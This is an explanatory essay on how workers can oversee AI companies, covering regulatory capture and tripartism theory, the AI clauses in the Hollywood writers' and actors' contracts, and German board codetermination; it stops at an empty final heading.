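# Worker voice in the governance of AI companies: unions, board seats, safety representatives and employee protest

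## What does it mean for workers to oversee an AI company?

On 12 November 2026 two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that resolves disputes between employers and unions, to trigger a ballot on whether they should represent about 1,000 staff at Google DeepMind, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The staff behind the union drive object to the company's military contracts. Google DeepMind, like OpenAI and Anthropic, is an AI lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Worker oversight of an AI lab includes any way workers find out what the company is doing and press it to change course. Some of these methods are backed by law, while others depend on little more than the willingness of staff to make trouble.

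The usual vocabulary comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. A person who dislikes what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Google employees used voice in 2018 when they protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and those who resigned over it used exit. Exit tends to be easier. Hirschman later explained that he had treated exit as generally involving no sacrifice unless loyalty got in the way, while voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. He also came to think he had underrated voice, partly because some people find campaigning worthwhile in itself.

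Workers who leave an organisation can weaken the voice of those who stay. In a reprinted extract, Hirschman (1994) described voice as "fatally weakened" once an organisation's most valuable members leave. At an AI lab, the staff with the firmest objections may also have the best offers elsewhere, and if they go, colleagues who share their worries lose their strongest advocates. Those who stay risk reprisals if they speak up alone, and one person rarely gains enough from doing so to justify the trouble, so most of the channels that matter are collective.

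A union is an organisation through which workers deal with an employer as a group. Its main tool is collective bargaining, which means negotiating one enforceable contract for a whole group of workers. This normally requires recognition, which means the employer accepts, voluntarily or because the law compels it, that the union bargains for a defined group. A works council is a body that a workplace's employees elect, with legal rights to receive information, to be consulted and, on some matters, to withhold consent. Works councils are one form of codetermination, the legal right of employees to share in a company's decisions. The other form is seats on the board, which in Germany means the supervisory board that appoints and oversees the firm's managers. A safety representative, chosen by colleagues or a union, has a narrower role, with legal powers to inspect the workplace and raise hazards.

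### Why an inspector may not be enough

Governments already employ inspectors, so anyone arguing for a role for workers has to explain what goes wrong when a regulator deals with a firm alone. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) offers an explanation, starting from a pollution example by the political scientist John Scholz. In the example, a firm can comply in good faith or evade, and a regulator can be flexible or insist on every rule. The figures below show how much sulphur the regulator gets out of the air each year and how much the firm pays.

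| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict, regardless of what the other does. If each follows its own advantage, they end up with 75 tons removed for $3 million, although both would have preferred 100 tons for $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

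A regulator and a firm have a way out if they expect to deal with each other many more times. Each can cooperate until the other cheats, then retaliate, then forgive. Familiarity also helps them cooperate. An earlier study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few firms in a single industry, kept sending the same inspectors to the same companies and hired many inspectors from that industry.

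Unfortunately, corrupt bargains need the same conditions as useful cooperation. Two people who meet every month have time to learn whether they can trust each other with a secret. Rotating inspectors or binding them to strict rules breaks up both the corruption and the cooperation.

Capture, in the general sense, means that a regulator comes to care about the firm's interests, whether or not it is bribed. Ayres and Braithwaite model this with a weight, α, between 0 and 1. The captured regulator's payoff is α times the firm's payoff plus (1 − α) times the payoff it would have had uncaptured. Suppose each side scores *T* for cheating a cooperative partner, *R* when both cooperate, *P* when both are hostile and *S* for being cheated. A regulator that lets evasion pass ordinarily gets *S*, and would do better to retaliate and get *P*. Under capture, letting evasion pass is worth α*T* + (1 − α)*S*,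 while retaliating is still worth *P*. The regulator therefore stops retaliating once α exceeds (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *S*). With illustrative scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*, that threshold is one third, so a regulator can stop retaliating while still caring about the public nearly twice as much as it cares about the firm.

A little capture can be healthy, in their view, because a regulator that cares somewhat about costs will not pile extra demands on a firm that is already cooperating. Capture is harmful when it lets cheating go unpunished. AI seems prone to this harmful kind. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies fast innovation, concentrated resources and a wide gap between what firms and regulators know as conditions that make capture more likely, and gives AI tools as a prime example of an industry with all three.

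### What the third party adds

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, in which a group from outside the firm and the agency joins the regulatory process. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, has a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute under the statute just as the regulator can.

The theory depends mostly on third parties having the power to prosecute. A firm that has won over its regulator gains nothing if another group can still take it to court, so it must win over that group too. If there are *N* such groups, and each costs as much to capture as the regulator, the total cost is *N* + 1 times as high, while the profit from escaping prosecution stays the same. If even one group cannot be bought, whatever the firm spends on capturing the others is wasted. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Ralph Nader, the American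 consumer campaigner, whom they say a company would be foolish to try to bribe.

They call workplace safety the simplest example of the idea. An elected union representative would accompany the inspector round the site, ask questions at the closing meeting and receive the inspector's report and later letters. If the inspector then failed to prosecute, or to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative could pursue the matter with the same legal standing as the inspector. Most Australian states had recently reformed their safety laws in roughly this way.

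Unions are well suited to overseeing safety because the workers near a machine want the protection that the safety statute is meant to provide, and they are there every day. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the value of daily presence with a nursing home, where the residents know whether dinner arrives hot but an inspector who visits once a year cannot. A union also brings organisation and expert help, and Ayres and Braithwaite expect worker oversight to fail without these. They would also let workers at non-union sites elect representatives, with public money for legal and technical advice.

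An obvious worry is that worker representatives will be zealots, since a union leader may win more votes by losing a dramatic fight than by accepting a dull settlement. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that exclusion causes much of this behaviour, because a group that cannot tell whether a firm is complying does best, under the payoffs they assume, to attack it regardless. Their evidence was thin and somewhat awkward for their argument. Scholz had found that safety enforcement in 34 American states worked less well where labour was more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and bad enforcement may well cause complaints. Other studies they drew on pointed to the opposite problem, worker representatives who were too weak, disorganised or apathetic to use their powers. Their article *Tripartism* (1991), an earlier version of the argument, describes the case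 as "purely theoretical".

### Who guards the guardians?

Firms can also capture a union or a campaign group, and a fourth party appointed to watch the third could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite propose contestable guardianship, in which whoever holds the third seat is at constant risk of losing it. They borrow the idea from the economics of markets, where even a very small number of sellers may keep prices low if they fear that a newcomer could easily enter and undercut them. For the third seat to be contestable, members must be able to see the deals their representatives strike, rivals inside the group must be able to stand against its leaders, and other groups must be able to compete for the seat.

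Worker oversight does not require every worker to pay attention. Most will walk past an inspection report on the notice board, but a few will read it, and a representative who knows that has a reason to behave. *Tripartism* describes a consumer federation that one of its authors worked for in the early 1980s. The federation could staff only about 50 of Australia's technical standards committees at a time. It declined seats on some others "for the time being" but asked for their drafts and minutes, which let those committees know that it could still send someone.

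*Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, judges this theory too trusting. It argues that interest groups exert influence in subtler and more varied ways than the theory allows, and that giving them regulatory powers is unlikely to serve the general welfare any better. The objection is strongest on the choice of the third party. *Tripartism* discusses letting political parties name their preferred groups in election platforms, or giving every citizen vouchers to assign to a group. For a workforce, the natural method is a vote among the workers, and much then depends on which workers can vote.

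### Which workers, and control over what?

Three groups of workers have a claim to oversee an AI company, and they want different things. Lab employees work directly for an AI lab. Data workers label, rate or moderate the material that labs use to train and check their models, usually as employees of a contractor. The third group is workers elsewhere, such as translators or call-centre staff, whose jobs AI changes. A researcher who holds shares in a lab gains when it sells its product to call centres, but call-centre staff may lose their jobs as a result. A data worker may mostly want better pay and steadier hours.

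Workers can sometimes organise across these lines. Google employees in the United States formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* notes that the union has negotiated agreements on behalf of Google's contractors, even though the parent company does not recognise it for bargaining.

The kind of control workers have matters as much as which workers have it. Most writing about workers and AI concerns how employers use AI at work. Thomas Kochan, a management professor at MIT, argued in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) that workers should help define the problems AI is to solve, rather than leave this to inventors and vendors. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) goes further and holds that unions act as representatives of the people when they negotiate the terms on which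 employers deploy AI. That is a fair description of a union bargaining over a hospital's scheduling software, for example, because the nurses it represents are the people the software schedules. It fits badly with a lab's decision to release a model, which affects millions of people who have no vote in any union there.

Ordinary bargaining may never give workers control over what a lab builds, releases and sells. When Google DeepMind's British staff first sought recognition in May 2026, their union wanted Israel and the US military to stop using Google's AI (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). The company refused two weeks later, and a spokesperson described the bargaining in question as covering "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). A generous contract on all three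 could leave every military deal in place. The organisers also want a right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026). That right would protect the objector, but the company could give the project to someone else unless enough colleagues also objected.

### Four tests for an overseer

Any group of workers that hopes to oversee an AI lab has to answer whether it knows enough, is independent, can compel the lab to do anything, and has the same interests as the public.

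Workers' main advantage as overseers seems to be what they know about the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that some risky conduct, such as releasing a model without following the company's own safety policy, may not break any law, so an outsider checking only for legal violations could miss it. But what workers know depends on their jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists people who might know of a large, undeclared computing operation, including researchers, data-centre maintenance crews, chip suppliers' staff, and people in finance and procurement. A union of lab researchers would leave out many of these people.

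An overseer's independence depends on what the company can do to them for saying no. A lab pays its employees, promotes them and can dismiss them, whereas a union with its own officers and funds has more freedom to object. Overseers may also go easy on a company without being pressured. Ayres and Braithwaite thought many regulators do so because they want a quiet working life or have come to believe that what is good for the company is good for the country. People who have chosen to build AI for a living could easily believe something similar about their lab.

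Being heard by a company gives workers a check on it only if they also have the power to compel it. Britain's Corporate Governance Code prescribes ways for companies to hear from employees, but it is soft law, and *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies can respond with "hollow, tokenistic efforts". Ayres and Braithwaite make the related point that a boss may have little reason to cultivate a particular worker until colleagues elect that worker as a safety representative with the power to stop production.

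It is hardest to judge whether the workers' interest matches the public's. Ayres and Braithwaite deny that any objective standard separates public interests from private ones. They look for the group best placed to fight for whatever a statute already protects, and would enlist car-rental firms to police the quality of cars. This works because a legislature has already decided what the public is owed, and they limit their simple model to laws of that kind. Where no statute settles what an AI lab may release or to whom it may sell, workers have to rely on their own idea of the public good, which may partly reflect their own advantage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that licensed professions will lobby an AI regulator to require a licensed human to review any AI output that competes with their work. Such a rule might protect clients,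 the professions' fees, or both. Lab employees have mixed motives too. A DeepMind employee told WIRED that a recognised union would probably demand both an end to Google's contract with the Israeli military and some assurance about layoffs that automation makes possible.

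## What control over AI did the Hollywood writers and actors win?

Two American unions, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, struck against the film and television studios in 2023, partly over AI. Both won detailed AI rules that an arbitrator can enforce, so their contracts are a good example of what collective bargaining over AI can achieve. The unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services together.

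The writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 and reached a tentative deal on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The actors' strike lasted 118 days, SAG-AFTRA told its members on the day it ended. AI was at first a "seemingly lesser demand" (Fortune, 2023). The writers were also fighting over streaming pay, staffing levels and residuals, the payments that writers and actors get when a studio reuses their work. Those issues were harder to fit on a picket sign than a fight between humans and machines.

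According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the Guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that AI text not serve as source material, and that nobody train AI on scripts written under the contract. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios have always been wary of contract language about technology with no track record of use, and attributes the 2023 impasse over AI to that wariness.

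### The writers' contract

The AI rules form a new Article 72 in the agreement the WGA (2023) signed. They apply to generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce content. The definition excludes the older tools used to make computer-generated effects.

Under Article 72, AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", and nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns a writer pay and credit. The rule exists mainly to protect writers' pay, because a writer who rewrites an existing script earns less than one who starts from scratch. If a chatbot's draft counted as an existing script, a studio could generate a poor screenplay in minutes and pay a writer the lower rate to fix it.

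Under Article 72, a company that gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it must disclose that AI produced the text. The company cannot treat the text as "assigned material", which would reduce the writer's fee, or as source material, which would affect the writer's credit. It also cannot use the text to deny the writer "separated rights", which are the rights a writer keeps in an original story after selling the script, such as payments for sequels.

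The duty to disclose is narrower than the Guild's summary suggests. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page for members, states that a company must disclose whether any material it gives them is wholly or partly AI-generated. Under the contract, the duty applies only if the text has not been published or exploited before and the company instructs the writer to base their work on it. On a literal reading, a producer could give a writer a chatbot's notes as background reading without disclosing that AI generated them.

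A company cannot require a writer to use ChatGPT or similar tools to write a script, although it can require the use of software that checks for plagiarism. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent and must follow its policies. Anything they write using AI with that consent counts as their own literary material.

The Guild did not win the ban it sought on training AI on scripts. Instead, each side reserved its legal rights, so a writer who has kept certain rights in a script, or the Guild on that writer's behalf, can still argue that training AI on the script infringes those rights. The companies also agreed to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their current and planned uses of AI.

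### When a studio hands over an AI draft

Article 72 gives the example of a studio that uses a chatbot to produce a screenplay and then hires a writer, Writer A, to rewrite it. The studio must pay Writer A at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due to a writer who starts with no assigned material. The studio may generate as many AI drafts as it likes, but they don't reduce this fee or affect Writer A's credit or separated rights. If the studio then hires Writer B to rewrite Writer A's version, Writer B is owed only the minimum for a rewrite, and Writer A's script counts in determining the credits.

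If the studio breaks these rules, the remedy depends on what the writer has lost. In the case of credit, the studio first sends the writers and the Guild a notice of its proposed credits. Any of the writers, or the Guild, can ask for arbitration, and the studio must then hand over the scripts and any source material. A Guild committee normally decides within 21 business days, and the studio has to accept its decision. A studio that listed a chatbot's draft as source material would therefore have to defend this to a committee of the writers' union.

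Pay disputes go to a more neutral party, an arbitrator from a list in the contract. If the studio paid Writer A only a rewrite fee, the Guild could file a grievance, a written notice of the complaint, and take it to arbitration. Companies also owe interest of 1.5% a month on initial pay they deliver late.

The contract that the WGA (2026) signed sets deadlines for both the Guild and the studio in certain disputes over separated rights in films. The Guild has 90 days after the credits are final to claim the rights for a writer. The studio then has 30 days to object, up from 20 in the previous contract, and if it misses the deadline, the writer gets the rights. If the studio objects, the writer loses the claim unless the Guild contests the objection or starts arbitration within 60 days.

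### Copies of actors

A studio can copy an actor to save money. SAG-AFTRA's guide for members, *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), defines a digital replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology. The rules in the union's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) depend on how the studio got the copy and what it does with it.

| Type of digital performer | Consent | Pay under the 2023 contract |
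|---|---|---|
| Replica made with an actor's participation while employed on a film | To create it, and again for new footage or sound, unless the scene stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded | The days the actor would otherwise have worked |
| The same replica in a different production | Separate consent, usually not at the time of hiring | Negotiable, with a minimum usually at the day rate |
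| Recognisable replica of an actor whom the studio has not hired for the film | Written consent before release | Negotiable, with no minimum |
| Replica of a background actor (an extra) | Much as for other employed actors | A day's pay for a scan on a day with no other work; a principal actor's minimum if the replica plays a principal role |
| Synthetic performer, who looks human but is not recognisable as anyone | None | Whatever the union can negotiate, if anything |

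For a replica made on the job, the producer must give the actor 48 hours' notice of the scan, or notice at the time of hiring if the actor is hired less than 48 hours before it. The actor must sign or initial the consent separately from the rest of the contract, and any consent to use the replica must include a "reasonably specific description" of the use. The consent remains valid after the actor's death unless the actor limited it.

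Under the pay rule, if an actor works for one day and the studio then uses the replica in scenes that would have taken the actor three more days, for example, the studio owes three more days' pay. But the producer estimates the number of days, in good faith and by objective criteria, and the studio owes nothing extra if the actor's existing fee would have covered the work. In one of the contract's examples, an actor with a major role in an hour-long television programme works three days and the replica does the equivalent of another three, for no additional pay.

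Extras get one protection that is more about jobs than consent. Producers cannot use replicas to avoid hiring the number of extras that the contract covers for a scene.

Claims under all these rules go to arbitration, but the arbitrator can award only money. An actor whose replica appears in a scene without consent can win damages but cannot have the scene removed. The actor's right to refuse therefore deters a studio only about as much as the damages it expects to pay for violating it.

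Some actors thought the whole approach was a mistake. Matthew Modine explained why he would vote against the deal in a statement carried by Bleeding Cool. Opponents, in a statement carried by Screen Daily, called the arrangement a "Faustian bargain" and warned that employers could make consent to AI a condition of every future job. Their warning was fair for replicas used in the film an actor is joining. The deal lets a producer obtain consent in the actor's employment contract, and nothing in its AI sections prevents the producer from hiring someone else if the actor refuses. The writers' deal, by contrast, bars employers from making AI use a condition of employment. Actors have stronger protection for replicas in later films, because a studio generally cannot ask for consent to those at the time of hiring.

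In SAG-AFTRA's announcement, the union's president, Fran Drescher, called the terms "the most progressive AI protections ever written". The union's leaders gave a more modest and, I think, more persuasive defence in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023), saying that "if there's no language on the page, there's nowhere to start to build". They would have to return in 2026 to build on the terms.

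### The 2026 contracts

The writers renewed first. In April 2026 they ratified a new contract, which runs to 1 May 2030, by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). The Guild's main aim this time was to rescue its health fund. According to a WGA summary, the shrinking industry had left fewer writers in work just as medical costs were rising, and the contract provides at least $321 million in extra money for the fund over four years.

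The writers kept all their AI terms from 2023 and added one clause. If a company licenses scripts to an outside firm to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the Guild in writing and, if the Guild asks, meet to discuss the licence. The A.V. Club judged in *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* that this would make such licensing "slightly more onerous". The Guild cannot veto the licence, and the company need not pay writers anything, because the contract provides only for a discussion of "remuneration, if any". Accounts of the clause differ on this point, and the Guild's own web page can give the impression that writers are paid when notice is given.

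The clause also has a gap because it covers only paid licences to a "non-affiliated third party" for AI systems that the public can use. Amazon Studios is on the contract's list of companies, and Amazon trains its own AI models. On this wording, Amazon Studios could let another part of Amazon train on its scripts without telling the Guild.

SAG-AFTRA's members approved their contract in June with 91.4% of votes in favour. Screen Daily put turnout at 19.3%, so about 18% of eligible members voted for it. The contract runs to 30 June 2030.

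The actors did more building than the writers. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes about a dozen changes on AI, many of which close gaps in the 2023 text:

- Studios can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning anyone, and the employment rules apply to these replicas too.
- A recognisable replica of an actor whom the studio has not hired now earns at least the day rate, and can earn residuals.
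- From July 2027, studios need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.
- A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same rules.

The hardest bargaining concerned synthetic performers. In 2023 the union had won only notice of their use and a chance to negotiate. Before the 2026 talks, observers expected it to demand that studios using a synthetic performer pay a fund what a human would have earned in the role. People called this the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

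The studios agreed that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". The producer must notify the union, bargain, and show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. The comparison with a replica matters because a replica can do most of what a synthetic performer can, but the producer must get the real actor's consent and pay them. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages a human would have earned.

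Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this helps the actors, because a studio cannot know how an arbitrator will read the phrase. He expects each dispute to take about a month, which is a long time for a production with a sound stage booked. His argument seems plausible while synthetic performers are rare, but a few early rulings in the studios' favour could remove the uncertainty that deters them.

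### Adverts and video games

Advertisers had already accepted something close to the Tilly Tax. Under the union's 2025 advertising contract, a producer who puts a synthetic performer in a commercial alongside a human lead must pay one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). SAG-AFTRA told members that the contract also had the first restrictions on using performers' work to train AI. Both terms apply without an arbitrator having to decide what counts as valuable.

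Video game performers struck in 2024 and 2025, with AI a central issue. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, their settlement runs to October 2028 and raised minimum pay by 15.17% at once, with three further rises of 3%. Together these come to about 26%. The most useful AI term may be the one requiring employers to report, within 90 days of a game's release, which characters used a digital replica and how the performer's pay was calculated. Without it, a voice actor would have little chance of finding out, since nobody can play through every line of a large game.

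The approach is still spreading. In October 2026, SAG-AFTRA's members ratified two television animation contracts with further AI protections (Ray 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

### Do the studios obey?

There is little public evidence either way. The WGA's western branch keeps a list of its actions on AI, and the version of 13 November 2026 contains letters, bills and court briefs but no grievances or arbitrations. The listed items are all policy actions, though, so a writer's complaint about an AI draft might never appear there. The regular meetings with studios are confidential.

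Breaches may also be hard to detect. A writer who receives a chatbot's draft with a human name on it may never know. The Guild asks members who come across AI at work to contact it, but their reports are much better at catching breaches that writers can see, such as a studio making them use ChatGPT, than breaches of a rule that depends on the studio's honesty about where a document came from.

Critics have also asked how much the studios gave up. Grindley, in *A Pyrrhic Victory*, points out that clauses meant to curb AI assume that studios will use it. Nothing in Article 72 explicitly forbids a studio to film an AI script without hiring a writer. The closest provision is a promise not to publish or exploit AI text to evade the pay rules. *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from the labour relations consultancy LRI Online, argues that the article protects the studios as much as the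 writers. This is true of some provisions, such as a studio's right to refuse to let a writer use AI if that would endanger the studio's copyright in the script. But the pay rules removed a saving that studios could have made on every AI draft, and studios seem unlikely to have given that up without pressure.

### What the contracts cannot reach

The contracts bind only the companies that hire writers and actors. OpenAI does not hire screenwriters under the Guild's contract, so the Guild cannot file a grievance against it for training on their scripts. In December 2024 the Guild wrote to the heads of seven studios asking them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work, and in September 2026 its magazine was still urging the studios to "come off the sidelines" (Henerson, 2026). In October 2026 the unions filed a brief supporting The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft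 and OpenAI. SAG-AFTRA has turned to Congress over deepfakes, and its open letter supporting a bill called the NO FAKES Act drew 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026).

A union of lab employees would not have this problem, because it would bargain directly with the lab as its members' employer. It could borrow much from Hollywood, including regular meetings about planned uses of AI, written notice of certain deals, and an outside arbitrator. But nearly all the Hollywood rules protect someone's pay, credit or likeness, and an arbitrator can put a price on those. A military contract or an unsafe release does not reduce the lab staff's wages, and the law might not require the lab to bargain over either.

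Lab employees would also need comparable bargaining strength. SAG-AFTRA has about 160,000 members, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement* (2026), and the writers' contract covers hundreds of companies. When a studio accepts limits on AI, its main rivals accept them too, whereas an AI lab that made a similar concession to its staff would be doing so alone.

The studios also knew from experience that the unions could stop production for months. It is hard to tell how much this still mattered in 2026. A walkout by the actors "never seemed to be in the cards", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, yet they improved their AI terms considerably. The writers got much less on AI, though they had put health care first. Perhaps the memory of the 2023 strikes was enough to win concessions, or perhaps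 the studios made concessions on uses of AI that they had no immediate plans for.

AI could weaken strikes, since a studio with good digital replicas of its actors might keep filming while they picket. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract forbids studios from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Article 72 gives writers no equivalent protection against AI scripts. The studios asked for four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), so neither union is due to renegotiate its main contract until 2030. By then AI may be able to do much more of the work that stopped during the 2023 strikes.

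## What can employees do from company boards and works councils?

The Hollywood unions had to strike before the studios would agree to contractual limits on AI, whereas German employees get some of their influence by law. In most large companies they elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers and approves the biggest decisions, and in almost any workplace they can elect a works council. Board seats look especially promising for AI labs because a supervisory board deals with investments and new lines of business, which an American employer might never have to bargain over.

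### Three kinds of German board

Three German laws set out how many board members employees get. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951) covers coal, iron and steel companies. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) covers other companies with more than 2,000 employees, and the *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004) covers those with more than 500. Only employees in Germany count towards the thresholds, according to *Codetermination in Germany* (Fulton, 2020).

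| Companies covered | Employee side of the board | If the two sides disagree | Number of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, iron and steel, over 1,000 employees (1951 law) | Five of 11 members on a standard board | A neutral eleventh member decides | About 30 |
| Others with over 2,000 employees (1976 law) | Half of 12, 16 or 20 members, depending on the company's size | The chair, normally from the shareholder side, has a second vote | 641 in 2016 |
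| Others with 501 to 2,000 employees (2004 law) | One third | The shareholder side has the votes to win | About 1,500 |

Only the coal and steel law denies shareholders the last word. The neutral member normally needs the support of at least three members from each side. If the sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee proposes candidates to the shareholders' meeting, which can make its own choice only if that process fails. The employee side can also veto the appointment of the labour director, who manages personnel.

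The employee side has 10 of the 20 seats on the largest boards under the 1976 law. Six go to ordinary employees, three to trade union representatives and one to a member of the executive staff, who has powers such as hiring and firing. The union seats make the employee side somewhat more independent of the company, though the executive's seat may make it less so.

### How shareholders win a tied vote

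Suppose a company with a 20-member board wants to take on a large military contract that needs the board's approval. All ten shareholder members are in favour and all ten employee members are against.

The outcome depends on who chairs the board. Electing a chair in the first ballot takes two thirds of all members, or 14 votes, so the employee members can block any candidate. In the second ballot, the shareholder members alone choose the chair, and the employee members choose the vice-chair.

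The board then votes on the contract and splits 10–10. A motion needs a majority, so the contract fails for the moment. If the board votes again and ties again, the chair gets a second vote, which the vice-chair never does, and the contract passes 11–10.

Employees can therefore win only when the shareholder side is divided. One abstention on that side is enough, because the contract then fails by ten votes to nine. On a 21-member board with seven employee members, four of the 14 shareholder members would have to change sides to defeat the contract. The employee side can also split. If its executive votes for the contract, it passes by 11 to nine without a tie-breaking vote from the chair.

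Employees have a little more influence over who runs the company. Appointing a top manager takes 14 of the 20 votes on the first ballot. If no candidate gets them, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose someone, and the board votes again, when 11 votes are enough. The chair gets a second vote only if that ballot also fails. Shareholders can therefore still appoint a chief executive the employees dislike, but the process is slow and hard to keep quiet. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the 1976 law in 1979, partly because it left shareholders with this slight advantage.

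Contested votes seem to be uncommon. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) cites accounts of boards that decide most matters unanimously, and Fulton reports that the two sides often meet separately beforehand. Managers may drop or soften a plan when they learn that the employee side will fight it, or the employee members may give in because they know they would lose. Either would lead to a unanimous vote, and board meetings are confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell which happened.

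### Loyalty and secrecy

Employee members have the same legal duties as shareholder members. They must act in the company's best interests and can be personally liable for damage they cause through carelessness. They have no general duty to protect the public. The coal and steel law comes closest to imposing one, since it lets union federations object to a proposed employee member who seems unlikely to work "for the good of the company and the economy as a whole".

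They must also keep the board's confidential reports and discussions secret. Under German company law, a board member who reveals a company secret without permission can go to prison for up to a year, or up to two years if the company is listed on a stock exchange. Prosecutors can act only if the company asks them to. If the suspect sits on the supervisory board, the request can come from the management board, which the supervisory board oversees.

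An employee representative on an AI lab's board might learn that the lab was about to release a model that had failed its safety tests. The representative could question the managers, try to persuade the shareholders' representatives and vote against the release, but could not tell colleagues or a journalist unless a whistleblower law protected the disclosure.

Secrecy also makes it harder for employees to hold their representatives to account, and Ayres and Braithwaite's contestable guardianship depends on that accountability. German employees can vote out a board member at the next election, typically after four years, but they may not know what the member did in the meantime. Removing a member early is very hard under the 1976 law, because three quarters of the relevant employees must request it and a three-quarters majority must then approve it in a vote.

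The law does give employee board members some independence from management. The company may not obstruct them or hold back their careers because of what they do on the board. They receive the same fees as shareholder members, and unions encourage them to give most of the money to union-linked bodies, including the foundation that published Fulton's guide. Giving the money away reduces the temptation to please management in order to keep a well-paid seat.

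### Effects on pay, profits and jobs

Economists have mostly studied whether employee board members raise wages or harm the business. Simple comparisons between companies with and without them are unreliable, because the companies required to have them are larger, and larger companies tend to pay more anyway.

Jäger and colleagues found a better comparison in a change to German law. Until August 1994, every new stock corporation not owned by a single family had to give employees a third of its board seats, whatever its size. The reform exempted new corporations with 500 or fewer employees, but older ones had to keep their employee members. Two similar companies founded a few months apart, one before the reform and one after, therefore had permanently different boards. The study compared companies founded within two years of the change.

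Companies with employees on their boards paid between 0.4% and 2.3% more, depending on the method, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The main comparison ruled out a rise above 4%. Employees did not get a larger share of what the company produced, they were no less likely to leave, and profits were about the same. The study found no sign that owners invested less, which critics of codetermination had predicted would happen if employees could claim part of the returns. A summary of an early version by Jäger and colleagues put long-term capital 40% to 50% higher in companies with employees on their boards, but the revised paper reports only that investment rose "if anything".

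Fewer than a tenth of these companies had more than 500 employees, and the study compared boards with one-third employee membership to boards with none. It therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if employees got half the seats at a company with thousands of staff.

Finland is a test case for employee voice with very little formal power. A 1991 law gave employees at companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation, in a form to be agreed with the company. If they could not agree, employees could elect a fifth of the members of either a board or a management group, and the company chose which. Most companies settled on an advisory council. Even employees with a full board seat had no say in choosing managers, setting managers' pay or responding to a strike.

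Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies above and below the 150-employee line, before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7% at the companies the law covered. The share of employees who lost their jobs and were left out of work fell by about two percentage points, or 14%, during a deep recession. Voluntary moves to other jobs hardly changed, which fits poorly with Hirschman's idea that people who can speak up are less likely to leave. The employee representatives said their main aims were to prevent layoffs and keep jobs stable. They also said they had no direct power over decisions, so they may have achieved these aims by sharing information or by persuasion.

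*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) used records of Norway's workers, companies and boards from 2004 onwards. People who moved to a company with employee directors earned more, and their pay was steadier. But such companies were also larger and more unionised. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers reported that the gains disappeared once they accounted for these two differences. They concluded that workers would not benefit from a law requiring employee directors. Good pay at a German company like Siemens may likewise reflect its size and unionisation rather than the employee directors on its board.

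### Small effects or weak rights?

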